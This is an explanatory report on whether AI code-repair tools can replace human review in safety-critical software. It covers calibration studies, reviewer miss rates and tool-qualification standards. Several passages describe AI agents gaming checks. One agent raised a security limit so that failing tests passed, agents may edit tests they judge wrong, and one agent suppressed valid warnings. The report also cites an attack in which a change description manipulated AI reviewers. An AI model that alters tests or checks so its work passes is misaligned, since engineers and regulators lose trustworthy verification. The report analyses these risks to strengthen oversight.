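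The researchers ran the tool on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and each warning took about four minutes and cost about 3 cents. The tool classified 696 warnings as genuine and 304 as false alarms, and 968 of the resulting changes passed every check. One of the researchers then inspected 291 cases by hand, one for each rule in the set.

| Agent's decision | Cases inspected | Decision correct | Final change correct |
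|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | 191 | 186 (97.4%) | 170 (89.0%) |
| Suppress the warning | 100 | 81 (81.0%) | 81 (81.0%) |
| Total | 291 | 267 (91.8%) | 251 (86.3%) |

The agent was much more reliable when it decided to fix the code than when it decided to suppress the warning. It wrongly suppressed 19 valid warnings. Joos and colleagues regard this as the safer mistake, because suppressing a warning doesn't change what the program does. In safety-critical code, however, suppressing a valid warning hides a real violation from later reviewers. A tool that suppresses MISRA warnings by itself would also be approving its own deviations from the standard.

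The inspected cases also give a rough error rate for the code edits that passed every check. Of the edits that addressed a genuine warning, 178 passed, and 8 of those were wrong. The agent also tried to fix five warnings that needed no fix. Depending on how many of those five edits passed the checks, between 4.5% and 7.1% of the accepted edits were wrong, which is two to four times the reporting tool's threshold. The rate in everyday work could be higher or lower because the sample gives every rule equal weight.

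About half of the 24 wrong decisions arose because the model contradicted evidence it had already collected. Most of the others involved rules with unclear documentation. A stronger model might avoid the contradictions, but the poorly documented rules would still need a better explanation or a person's judgement.

The final checks were also less independent than they appear. In one repair, the agent limited how far a compressed archive could expand, to stop an attacker from exhausting the computer's memory. Two tests then exceeded the limit, so the agent raised it and the tests passed. The new limit may be reasonable, but the agent based it on the tests rather than on a security requirement. The agent may also edit tests it believes are wrong, which a team should not allow if it skips review because those tests pass.

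### How well confidence scores work for code

CodeCureAgent gives a verdict with reasons, but setting a threshold requires a numerical score. The obvious source is the model's token probabilities, and three studies from 2026 test how far a team can rely on them.

*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested seven models that label existing code but do not repair it. The models looked for vulnerabilities in C functions from two open-source projects and for defects in C and C++ competition programs. The researchers compared 13 confidence and uncertainty scores for each model. They measured calibration with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and accuracy across the groups.

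Before correction, the error ranged from about 2 to 49 percentage points for vulnerabilities and reached 72 points for defects. The researchers then applied standard corrections, which learn from past predictions how to convert a score into a probability. The two more effective corrections often reduced the error to a few points, and sometimes to less than one.

Correcting the scores barely improved how they ranked the predictions. A correction that always turns a higher score into a higher probability leaves the predictions in the same order, so a team that accepts the top 30% accepts the same ones as before. The correction can improve the team's estimate of how risky those predictions are without reducing the risk. Correction cut one defect score's calibration error from 72 points to 0.1, but that score still ranked predictions worse than the best scores did.

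Correcting the scores can make a cut-off less precise. Isotonic regression, one of the correction methods, often converts many different scores into the same probability. If the cut-off falls at that probability, the choice of which of the tied predictions to accept is arbitrary.

A low average error can also hide a large error in one band of scores. After the best correction, the CodeBERT model's ordinary confidence score was still off by 12.5 points in its worst band for vulnerabilities. A team whose cut-off fell in that band could not rely on the low average.

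In the second study, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on Python coding tasks. For each of 23 risk scores, some computed before the model had written anything, they calculated the chance that the score would rate a failing program riskier than a passing one. Guessing would give 50%, and the chance never exceeded 70%. The best score differed from model to model.

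Accepting only the highest-confidence programs sometimes raised the pass rate. On one set of basic tasks, 66% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs passed overall, compared with 80% of its highest-confidence quarter. OpenCoder's pass rate was about 71% whether the researchers kept every program or only the highest-confidence tenth.

On a harder set of 1,140 tasks, choosing programs by confidence score could be worse than choosing them at random. CodeLlama passed 6.5% of the tasks and Qwen2.5-Coder passed 8.2%, so a random tenth of each model's programs, about 114, would have contained about seven passing programs from CodeLlama and nine from Qwen2.5-Coder. The tenth with the highest confidence scores contained none from either model.

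Calibration again made the stated probabilities more accurate on average without helping to identify the failures. For CodeLlama on the harder tasks, it cut their average squared error from 0.856 to 0.061. But giving every program the model's overall pass rate, just as the tool gives all of its repairs a 90% chance, would have produced almost exactly the same error.

The researchers also told models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to say "I don't know". In their example, OpenCoder was asked to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, but wrote a program that checks for a sum. They report the same pattern in the other models.

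Further training can also change what a confidence score means. After OpenCoder was trained to follow instructions, its average token confidence in failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, but its confidence was no better a guide to which programs would fail. A team that updates its model would therefore have to test its confidence cut-off again.

Internal signals may eventually work better than token probabilities. Two of the models showed more scattered patterns of internal activity for failing programs than for passing ones. This is an early result, and using it requires access to the model's internals.

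### Scores that focus on the edit

The third study, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is the closest to automatic repair and has the most encouraging results. It tested 14 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models fixed 777 bugs and 1,041 vulnerabilities that a static analyser had reported in JavaScript and TypeScript code, and made 900 changes that human reviewers had requested in nine languages.

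The researchers argue that averaging over all tokens hides uncertainty about the few that change, because a repair mostly copies existing code. Suppose a repair has 50 tokens, and the model gives 49 of them a probability of 0.99 but gives the U suffix only 0.40. The average is still 0.98, so the repair looks safe. The minimum token probability, which was the researchers' best score, is 0.40, low enough to show that the edit is doubtful.

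They converted each score into a probability by fitting a curve to past repairs, a method called Platt scaling. This often failed with averages because nearly every repair received the same probability. With the minimum, the calibration error for bug fixes was between 4 and 8 percentage points. Fitting a separate curve for each group of similar repairs reduced the error to between 2 and 6 points.

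The separate curves helped most with reviewers' requests, which are more varied than analyser warnings. For these requests, the error range fell from 6–26 points to 6–18. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report the best of the settings they tried, but they found that 20 to 40% of the new data was enough to choose settings that worked about as well.

The study also used indirect measures of correctness. The researchers counted a repair as correct if it matched the developers' fix exactly or, on a looser measure, brought the code any closer to that fix. For vulnerabilities, they also counted repairs that passed the static analyser. A good repair can fail the exact-match test because it is written differently, and a wrong repair can pass either of the other two.

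To see whether the scores could support a cut-off, the researchers discarded repairs below a chosen confidence and checked how many of the rest were correct. The highest cut-off their method could support on any task was about 0.91, for bug fixes judged by the looser measure. For the same bug fixes, it fell to 0.73 when a repair had to match the developers' fix exactly. At a cut-off of 0.91, up to 9 in 100 accepted repairs could be wrong. That may be useful to a developer deciding which suggestions to read, but the reporting tool would need a cut-off of 0.98 and the braking function 0.99998.

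All three studies used models far weaker than the best current ones, partly because the researchers needed access to token probabilities. Stronger models make fewer mistakes regardless of how well the score detects them, but they may not be better at recognising the mistakes they still make. These studies show that a model can improve in one respect without improving in the other.

### Measuring confidence where the threshold would sit

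A useful test would focus on the repairs a team proposes to apply without review. Lin and colleagues grouped repairs into ten equal bands of confidence, as is common. The top band, 90% to 100%, combines repairs with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and repairs with a 1 in 11 chance. A tool could therefore have a low calibration error and still be badly wrong about which of its repairs have less than a 2 in 100 chance of error.

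Even the low calibration errors in these studies are large compared with the thresholds. If a tool estimates a 1% chance that a repair is wrong and is off by 3 points, the real chance may be 4%, which is twice the reporting tool's limit of 2%.

Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend that a team first decide what error rate it can accept among the predictions it keeps. It should then use one set of examples to find the cut-off that keeps the most predictions within that limit, and check that cut-off, unchanged, on a second set, because a cut-off chosen from many candidates may have looked safe by luck. For repairs, the team would also have to check each class of repair separately, since a tool that is reliable on suffixes may be unreliable on null checks.

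A selective cut-off also increases the amount of data needed, because the error-free samples (150 repairs for the reporting tool and 150,000 for the braking function) have to come from the accepted repairs. If the cut-off accepts only the top 5%, the system has to make 3,000 repairs to supply the first sample and 3 million to supply the second. Engineers would also have to check each accepted repair thoroughly. The company would probably replace the model long before it had collected 3 million repairs.

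## Whether human reviewers catch what automation misses

Sending a repair to a reviewer makes the code safer only if the reviewer notices when the repair is wrong, so the harm that review prevents depends on how often reviewers miss bad repairs.

The rate that matters is how often reviewers catch wrong repairs that have already compiled, passed their tests and passed static analysis. None of the studies below measures this for safety-critical code, but several measure something close to it.

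### Why people overlook faults in automated work

The classic first statement of the problem is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial control. Designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to supervise the machine and handle whatever they could not automate. The operator's skills fade from lack of practice. Bainbridge also pointed to vigilance decline, writing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that her argument applies to code review only by analogy.

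A related problem is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the tool did not flag, as when a reviewer approves a bad null check because the analyser's report is clean. In an error of commission, a person follows the tool's wrong advice, as when a reviewer accepts an unnecessary null check because the tool recommended it.

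The safety report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. The same bias may affect code review, where approval takes one click and a rejection usually needs an explanation.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target object. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Reading code is a different task, but people reviewing a repair tool that is wrong once in 100 repairs are in a similar position. Most experiments on code review use programs that all contain faults, so they may overstate how alert reviewers are at work.

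### How many planted faults reviewers find

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of Java. They told participants to assume the code compiled and passed all its tests, as a machine-made repair normally does when it reaches a reviewer. The code had two security flaws. It wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

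| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with only the 7 relevant items | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Only one of the 33 reviewers without security instructions noticed the logged password. Some of the others said they had focused on structure or readability, and one assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Asking reviewers to look for security problems greatly improved detection, but the checklists made no significant further difference. Even so, more than half of those looking for security problems missed the password.

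The instruction costs nothing, but it can determine whether a review is worth its price. Suppose 4 in 100 repairs to the reporting tool are wrong. A $60 review prevents about $7 of expected harm if the reviewer catches 3% of the wrong repairs, and about $110 if the reviewer catches 46%. For the braking function, where 1 repair in 100 is wrong, even a 3% catch rate prevents $1,800 of expected harm, so the review is worth buying. But $58,200 of expected harm remains, which is a reason to add other checks or not make the repair at all.

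The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code online, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment did not finish it. Engineers who know a brake controller and are responsible for it might do better, though they might do worse after reviewing dozens of repairs in a day.

In an experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), described in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, starting from an AI's findings did not help reviewers find more of the serious problems. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small Java and Python programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. A third of the reviews started from nothing, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted issue.

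| Starting point | Planted issues found | Issues reported, on average | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Median 50% | 7.7 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | Median 50% | 11.8 | 56 minutes |
| Complete list of planted issues | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes |

With GPT-4's review, developers reported more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. The developers did not find more of the planted issues, which two independent developers had rated as more severe. They also saved no time, because they had to read and check GPT-4's comments, though the differences in time were too uncertain to show that it slowed them down.

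The AI's review also changed where people looked. GPT-4's review listed 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers who started from it added few others. They kept 89% of its findings and commented mostly on the places it had pointed out. In total, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the reviewers who started without it. If a person looks mainly where the model has already commented, both are more likely to miss the same issues, and the human review adds less protection than its miss rate alone would suggest.

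GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would list more of the planted issues. Most of those issues concerned maintainability rather than wrong behaviour, so the 50% figure is not an estimate of the share of wrong repairs that reviewers miss.

Human reviewers catch some faults that machines miss. The best AI reviewer in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, although the benchmark does not measure how often people catch bugs. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4, an older model, raised only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in 240 pull requests, although about 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems.

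### Reviewing code that AI has written

Reviewers might be more careful if they knew a machine had written the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which passages were labelled for each participant.

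Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The researchers did not count how many faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Khojah and colleagues also cite earlier research in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had written a patch. Reviewing this way would work poorly for repairs that have already passed those tests.

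*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a larger experiment that did measure decisions, in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code revision. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the surrounding code was complex. Whether the revision was labelled as written by a person or an AI had no detectable effect. An AI label therefore looks like a weak safeguard, and complex code needs more than a routine approval. This makes the null check the more worrying of the two running examples, because a reviewer has to follow the pointer through every caller to judge it.

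### Large changes and long queues

Reviewers also find less when they have too much to read. *Modern Code Review*, a teaching guide, gives the common rule that reviewers become much less effective once a change exceeds 200 to 400 lines. It cites a study of 212,687 pull requests in which 66 to 75% of detected defects were in changes of that size. That figure alone does not establish the rule, because it also depends on how many changes were that size and how many defects they contained.

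Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier controlled experiment that gives better evidence that reviewers' attention declines. Its 106 participants reviewed the same files in different orders and were more likely to find a bug if its file came early. An engineer who opens a batch of 500 suffix repairs may likewise check the first few carefully and skim the rest. The engineer's time would be better spent reviewing the script that made the edits.

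For single repairs of a few lines, the length of the review queue matters more than the size of the change. Reviewers seem to comment less than they used to. In data from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AI-written changes received 1.44 review comments per thousand lines in June 2026, and other changes received 1.82. These rates were 36% and 46% of the rate for non-AI changes in early 2024. The fall is consistent with overloaded reviewers, but it could also happen if automated checks removed more problems before review.

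Counts of missed bugs are also hard to interpret, because they leave out the bugs that reviewers caught. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites research at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the changes they approved. That figure is not a miss rate, which would be the share of all bugs that reviewers missed.

### What developers say about their reviews

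Surveys show more clearly how stretched reviewers feel. LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said pull requests had grown.

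The survey answers about understanding are more worrying than those about speed. Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, 58% said they understand a change's intent but not every detail. Another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, so their approval adds almost nothing to the automated checks. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects could spread.

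CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe that people cannot keep up, which is a reason for caution about the headline figure. However, AI review may not relieve the pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume. Of those surveyed, 46% worried that relying on AI would make reviews shallower. Respondents had found ways to deal with imprecise or badly presented AI comments, but offered no helpful strategy against overreliance.

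The 239 practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* judged AI-written changes partly by how easy they were to review, and did not reject them on principle. The study distinguishes ease of review from correctness. A repair can be correct without an explanation, or wrong despite a polished explanation and a full set of passing tests.

Surveys like these can show how much effort review takes and how confident reviewers feel, but they can't measure the share of faults reviewers miss, because reviewers don't know about the faults they overlooked. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 99.1% said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Only a quarter said they read every line before running such code. The first result shows that missing a bug is common, but not whether people miss one bug in ten or nine in ten. A company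 could learn more from its own records, but only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisation tracks the defects that reach production.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is based on 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions, which the researchers analysed with help from a language model. They theorise that AI can make review better or worse depending on the team's expertise and how it organises the work, but they treat this theory as a set of hypotheses to test. Their sources overrepresent early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of them.

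GitHub data from Agarwal and colleagues also complicate the claim that reviewers are growing careless. Among merged pull requests by AI agents, the share that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents' code. Agarwal and colleagues present the two findings as opposites, but both could be true, since more changes can get a review while each review becomes shallower. Fewer comments alone are also weak evidence of carelessness, because people have less to say about a change they approve.

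### Designs that keep reviewers attentive

The simplest way to help reviewers is to send them fewer changes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 repairs are wrong. Reviewers who check all 1,000 and miss half of the faults catch 5. If a filter instead sent them 200 repairs, including 8 of the wrong ones, they would catch more faults as long as they missed fewer than 3 of the 8. They would have more time for each repair, and a larger share of the repairs they saw would be wrong. But the 2 wrong repairs outside the 200 would get no review, so the team would have to discard the remaining 800 or accept them only in code where a fault would do little harm.

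Another approach is to show reviewers where the risk is. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) ran workshops with the toolmaker JetBrains in which 17 practitioners discussed the problems of reviewing AI-written changes. Seven of them returned to help design a solution. The resulting prototype takes a reviewer from an overview to a single file and then to a section of code. It marks the risk of each file and line because an AI agent presents all its code with the same apparent confidence.

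Of 43 people who watched an animated demonstration, 63% expected the design to reduce their review effort. The researchers had discarded another 54 survey responses as AI-generated. None of the 43 used the tool to look for faults, so its effect on how many faults reviewers miss is unknown. Tufano and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers who follow the markings may overlook a fault on an unmarked line. Meta's similar highlights left out the faulty lines in almost half of the cases.

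Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's opinion reduces overreliance on it. *Trusting the Tool* reports that such "cognitive forcing" has had this effect in other kinds of AI-assisted decisions. Tufano and colleagues also recommend showing an AI review only after the person has finished. This takes longer, since the reviewer has to inspect the code without help first.

Explanations can increase overreliance, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem. A compiler comparison for the U suffix meets this condition, but a paragraph arguing that a null check is safe does not, because the reviewer still has to trace the callers to check the argument. A tool can make that tracing easier without assessing whether the change is safe. In a small experiment that Tufano and colleagues describe, 11 practitioners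 and students used a tool that showed which other parts of a program a change could affect. They worked quickly and found more bugs than without it.

Teams can also limit or share the review workload. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026) examined more than 66,000 changes to Firefox and found that requesting review from a group rather than one person was associated with better reviews and no noticeable delay. Group requests also spread the work more evenly. The requests were not randomly assigned, so the changes sent to groups may have differed in other ways.

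Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect some changes after a long run of approvals, but they tested neither idea. A team would also struggle to detect fading attention from the wording of comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up study, found that simple text measures failed, partly because half of the comments had 11 words or fewer.

Planting known faults in the review queue, as Nouri and colleagues proposed, would measure reviewers' attention directly. Airport security does something similar when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Regular planted faults might also keep reviewers more alert, because faults would be less rare. The team would need a reliable way to remove each planted fault before it reached the product. None of the studies here measures how planted faults affect code reviewers.

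### What defect counts leave out

Supporters of human review can reply that reviewers do more than find bugs. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research in which 75% of the defects found in review concerned how easy the code is to maintain, not what it does. Reviewers also judge whether a change fits the design and solves the right problem. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) says that automation could remove benefits of people working together, such as sharing knowledge and feeling jointly responsible for the code.

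This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't always justify making every repair wait for approval. Engineers can learn from a repair by reading it after it has been merged, and they can often discuss the design before anyone writes the code. If most review comments are about maintainability, reviewers may also catch fewer dangerous faults than the number of comments suggests.

The argument for human review is strongest when the requirement is missing or wrong, as it may be for the null check. A reviewer who knows the controller may ask what should happen when the pointer is null, which no existing test covers. But few of LeadDev's respondents said they regularly have the context needed to ask this.

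### An experiment that would settle it

To test its reviewers, a carmaker could collect wrong repairs to its embedded C code that had passed the compiler, the static analyser, the tests and an AI reviewer. Independent experts would confirm each fault with more thorough tests and analysis. Some of the faults should come from missing or mistaken requirements, and a reviewer who asks the right question should get credit. The company would then mix these repairs with correct ones and give them to qualified engineers as part of their normal workload, with safeguards to keep them out of any vehicle.

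Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would see the tool's explanation and test report from the start. The other half would see them only after recording a verdict. The company would count the wrong repairs each group caught and the correct ones it rejected, and record how long each group took.

A study would need about 90 wrong repairs in each group to distinguish a miss rate of 50% from one of 70%. If 1 repair in 20 were wrong, each group would have to review 1,800 repairs, which would take 300 hours at ten minutes each. At a more realistic 1 in 100, it would take 1,500 hours. Each group would need to review even more repairs if a few engineers did most of the reviewing, because one person's verdicts tend to be alike.

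Koide and colleagues' rule would have the evidence it now lacks if the engineers caught most of the faults that every automated check had missed. If they caught very few, their approval would mainly record who was responsible, and the carmaker would have to find a better check for that class of repair or stop letting the tool make it.

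## What safety standards and regulators require, and when a tool can replace a reviewer

A carmaker could not stop reviewing code even if its data showed that reviewers caught very few faults, because it has to follow safety standards. Makers of aircraft and many medical devices also need a regulator's approval. The main standards predate AI repair tools, but they cover the similar question of when engineers may rely on a tool's output without checking it.

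### What the standards require of a code change

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A for code whose failure could be catastrophic to E for code with no effect on safety. Levels A to C require a check that the source code meets its most detailed requirements. At Levels A and B, this check must be independent, meaning that a person other than the developer does it or a tool provides the equivalent.

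The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as a way to comply with its rules. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) explains that before a manufacturer modifies approved software, its engineers should carry out a change impact analysis to identify what the change affects and what they must verify again. They should then do that verification and summarise the results for the regulator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has closely matching guidance.

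In the car industry, ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis for each change request, and authorised people then accept, reject or postpone the request. The standard also lists methods for checking the code and grades them by ASIL. It highly recommends inspection, a formal kind of code review, from ASIL B upwards, along with static analysis and tests based on requirements. A company may use a different combination if it can justify the choice.

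IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, allows a manufacturer to change controlled software only in response to an approved change request. The manufacturer must then repeat any verification the change invalidates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has based its quality rules on ISO 13485 since February 2026. That standard requires manufacturers to review, verify and approve design changes before implementing them. Under 2017 FDA guidance, a change that only restores a device to its cleared specification usually needs no new submission to the agency. Many bug fixes therefore reach patients without prior FDA review, which makes the manufacturer's own checks more important.

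| | DO-178C (aircraft) | ISO 26262 (cars) | IEC 62304 (medical devices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Change impact analysis | Impact analysis and approved request | Approved request |
| Checking the code | Review or analysis against requirements, Levels A to C | A justified mix of methods | Methods that the manufacturer defines, for the two higher safety classes |
| Independence | 30 of 71 objectives at Level A | Graded by ASIL for key documents such as the safety case | None specified for code checks |
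| Traceability | Between requirements, code and tests | Between requirements, design and tests | Between requirements, tests and risk controls, and from each change to its approval |
| After the edit | Verification that the analysis calls for | Verification that the analysis calls for | Any verification that the change invalidated |

None of these standards explicitly requires a person to approve each edited line. People authorise a change request, which could cover many edits of the same kind, and the company must then show that the edits are correct. Koide and colleagues' rule is therefore stricter than the standards, and company practice often is too. According to Zinovyeva and colleagues, developers of safety-critical software review every change and trace it to a requirement before committing it.

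The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies, but ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026 on a draft of the part that covers changes and tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists two other drafts. ISO 22440 will have an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could directly affect a repair tool. ED-324/ARP6983, planned for the end of 2026, deals mainly with AI inside aviation products.

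### How ISO 26262 classifies a tool

Tool qualification means gathering evidence that a company can trust a tool enough to reduce or drop the checks on its output. Under ISO 26262, the company first determines whether a tool needs qualification. It describes how it uses the tool and which checks follow, because, as Siemens points out, the answer depends on the use as well as the tool. It then answers two questions, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* summarises.

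1. **Tool impact (TI):** Could a malfunction introduce an error into a safety-related product, or fail to detect one? The tool gets TI1 if the company can argue that this is impossible, and TI2 otherwise.
2. **Tool error detection (TD):** How confident is the company that it would prevent or detect the wrong output? High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3.

The two answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL), using a mapping that Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* sets out.

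| Tool impact | Error detection | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | Not needed |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Needed |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Needed |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that a tool needs more evidence, not that it deserves more confidence. A tool can be unreliable and still be rated TCL1, the lowest level, if the company has good reason to expect that it would catch the tool's errors.

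A company must qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool by one or more of four methods: relying on past use of the tool, assessing how its maker developed it, validating it by testing it against its requirements, or choosing a tool whose maker followed a safety standard. For ASIL D code, ISO 26262 highly recommends the last two. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 compliance should all EDA tools be TCL1* calls it a misconception that every tool should reach TCL1, since a company may use TCL2 and TCL3 tools once it has qualified them.

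### Classifying a repair model

Suppose a carmaker uses a language model to repair MISRA violations in an ASIL D braking function. The model can introduce an error into the code, so it is TI2 in every version of the process. The company's chance of catching the error varies between versions. The table gives plausible classifications, but a real one would need evidence for each check.

| What happens after the model writes a repair | Error detection | Result |
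|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, independent tests based on requirements, and an engineer's review | TD1 | TCL1, no qualification |
| Static analysis and independent tests, but no engineer | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Static analysis and tests that the model may edit | TD3 | TCL3 |

All three rows use the same model. If the company removes the engineer, it also removes part of the reason for not qualifying the model. A carmaker could not use the TCL1 result in the first row to justify the process in the second.

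The first row is also less certain than it looks. ISO 26262 doesn't define a "high degree" of confidence numerically, and reviewers in the experiments described earlier often missed half or more of the planted faults. If 1 draft in 100 is wrong and the carmaker wants no more than 2 in 100,000 wrong repairs to remain, its checks must together catch at least 99.8% of the wrong drafts. A company that claims TD1 mainly because an engineer reads each patch is relying on a detection rate it has probably never measured.

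An AI reviewer could provide some of the missing confidence, but it can fail to detect errors, so it needs its own tool classification. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a security study in which the author's description of a change systematically influenced automated reviewers. An attacker who could test different descriptions on a copy of the review system succeeded in every case.

### A classification from NVIDIA

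*Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, a June 2026 presentation by Di Miscio and Saracino, classifies a language-model tool at NVIDIA that reviews software requirements for DriveOS, its operating system for vehicles. They estimate that comparing all the project's documents with each other would involve tens of millions of pairs and take people tens of thousands of working days.

The tool checks whether requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down. Only one of its eight processing stages is done mainly by a language model, and the tool cannot edit the requirements. It still gets TI2 because it could miss an error and falsely reassure engineers. Di Miscio and Saracino assign TD1 because of the tool's design, checks on its inputs and outputs, rules for how engineers use it, and later development steps that should expose a mistake. They therefore expect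 TCL1.

This result holds only if the tool's findings, which may support human review, are not the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. If engineers stopped reviewing whatever the tool had passed, its TD1 rating would lose much of its basis. NVIDIA's presenters also want to introduce AI reviewers before AI generators. They accept extra false alarms to reduce missed errors, since a false alarm leads only to one more review.

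*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) goes much further. It proposes using AI to design, write, test and review car software, with static analysis and code coverage as traditional checks and only a few human interventions. This is close to Monperrus's position but within ISO 26262, and Slotosch describes it as mainly theoretical. The two checks would not justify TD1 by themselves, because code coverage measures which code the tests ran, not whether the results were right.

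Stronger checks can improve the case for such a process. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) have a model write adaptive cruise control software, then run the code through a compiler, static analysis, unit tests and a driving simulator. When a unit test fails, the system withholds the details so that the model cannot tailor its code to that test. But the system labels code "safe" once it passes the static checks and simulations, so the label is only as reliable as those checks.

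### The same logic in aviation

Aviation uses a companion document, DO-330, for tool qualification. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), a company that relies on a tool's output must qualify the tool unless engineers manually verify all of that output.

The required tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest, depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the level of the software. A tool meets criterion 1 if it could insert an error into the airborne software. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* defines the other two criteria. A tool meets criterion 3 if it could fail to detect an error, and criterion 2 if the company also uses its result to skip some other verification or development step. The table combines these criteria with the levels in the FAA guidance.

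| Role of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other steps too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A model that repairs Level A code without anyone verifying its edits would therefore need TQL-1. An AI reviewer that replaced only the human code review would seem to need just TQL-5, the least strict level, but the company would still have to specify what the reviewer must detect and show that it does. The best reviewer in the Django experiment accepted 45% of wrong patches, so it would fail any useful specification.

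EASA (2026) applies the same rule to AI tools. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, it wrote that a tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify the output. If they rely on the output without that verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The agency also warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so a token approval would be a weak reason to skip qualification.

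### Code generators that replace code review

The best precedent for dropping code review is the qualified code generator. Engineers draw or write a model of a control system, and the generator turns it into C. One of the best known is KCG, the generator in the SCADE design tool, which Airbus has used for flight-control software. If a generator is qualified at the strictest level, engineers can skip reviewing the generated C against the model.

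Engineers still review the model against its requirements and test the compiled program on the target computer. KCG lets them do most of their review on the model, which is easier to understand than the generated C code.

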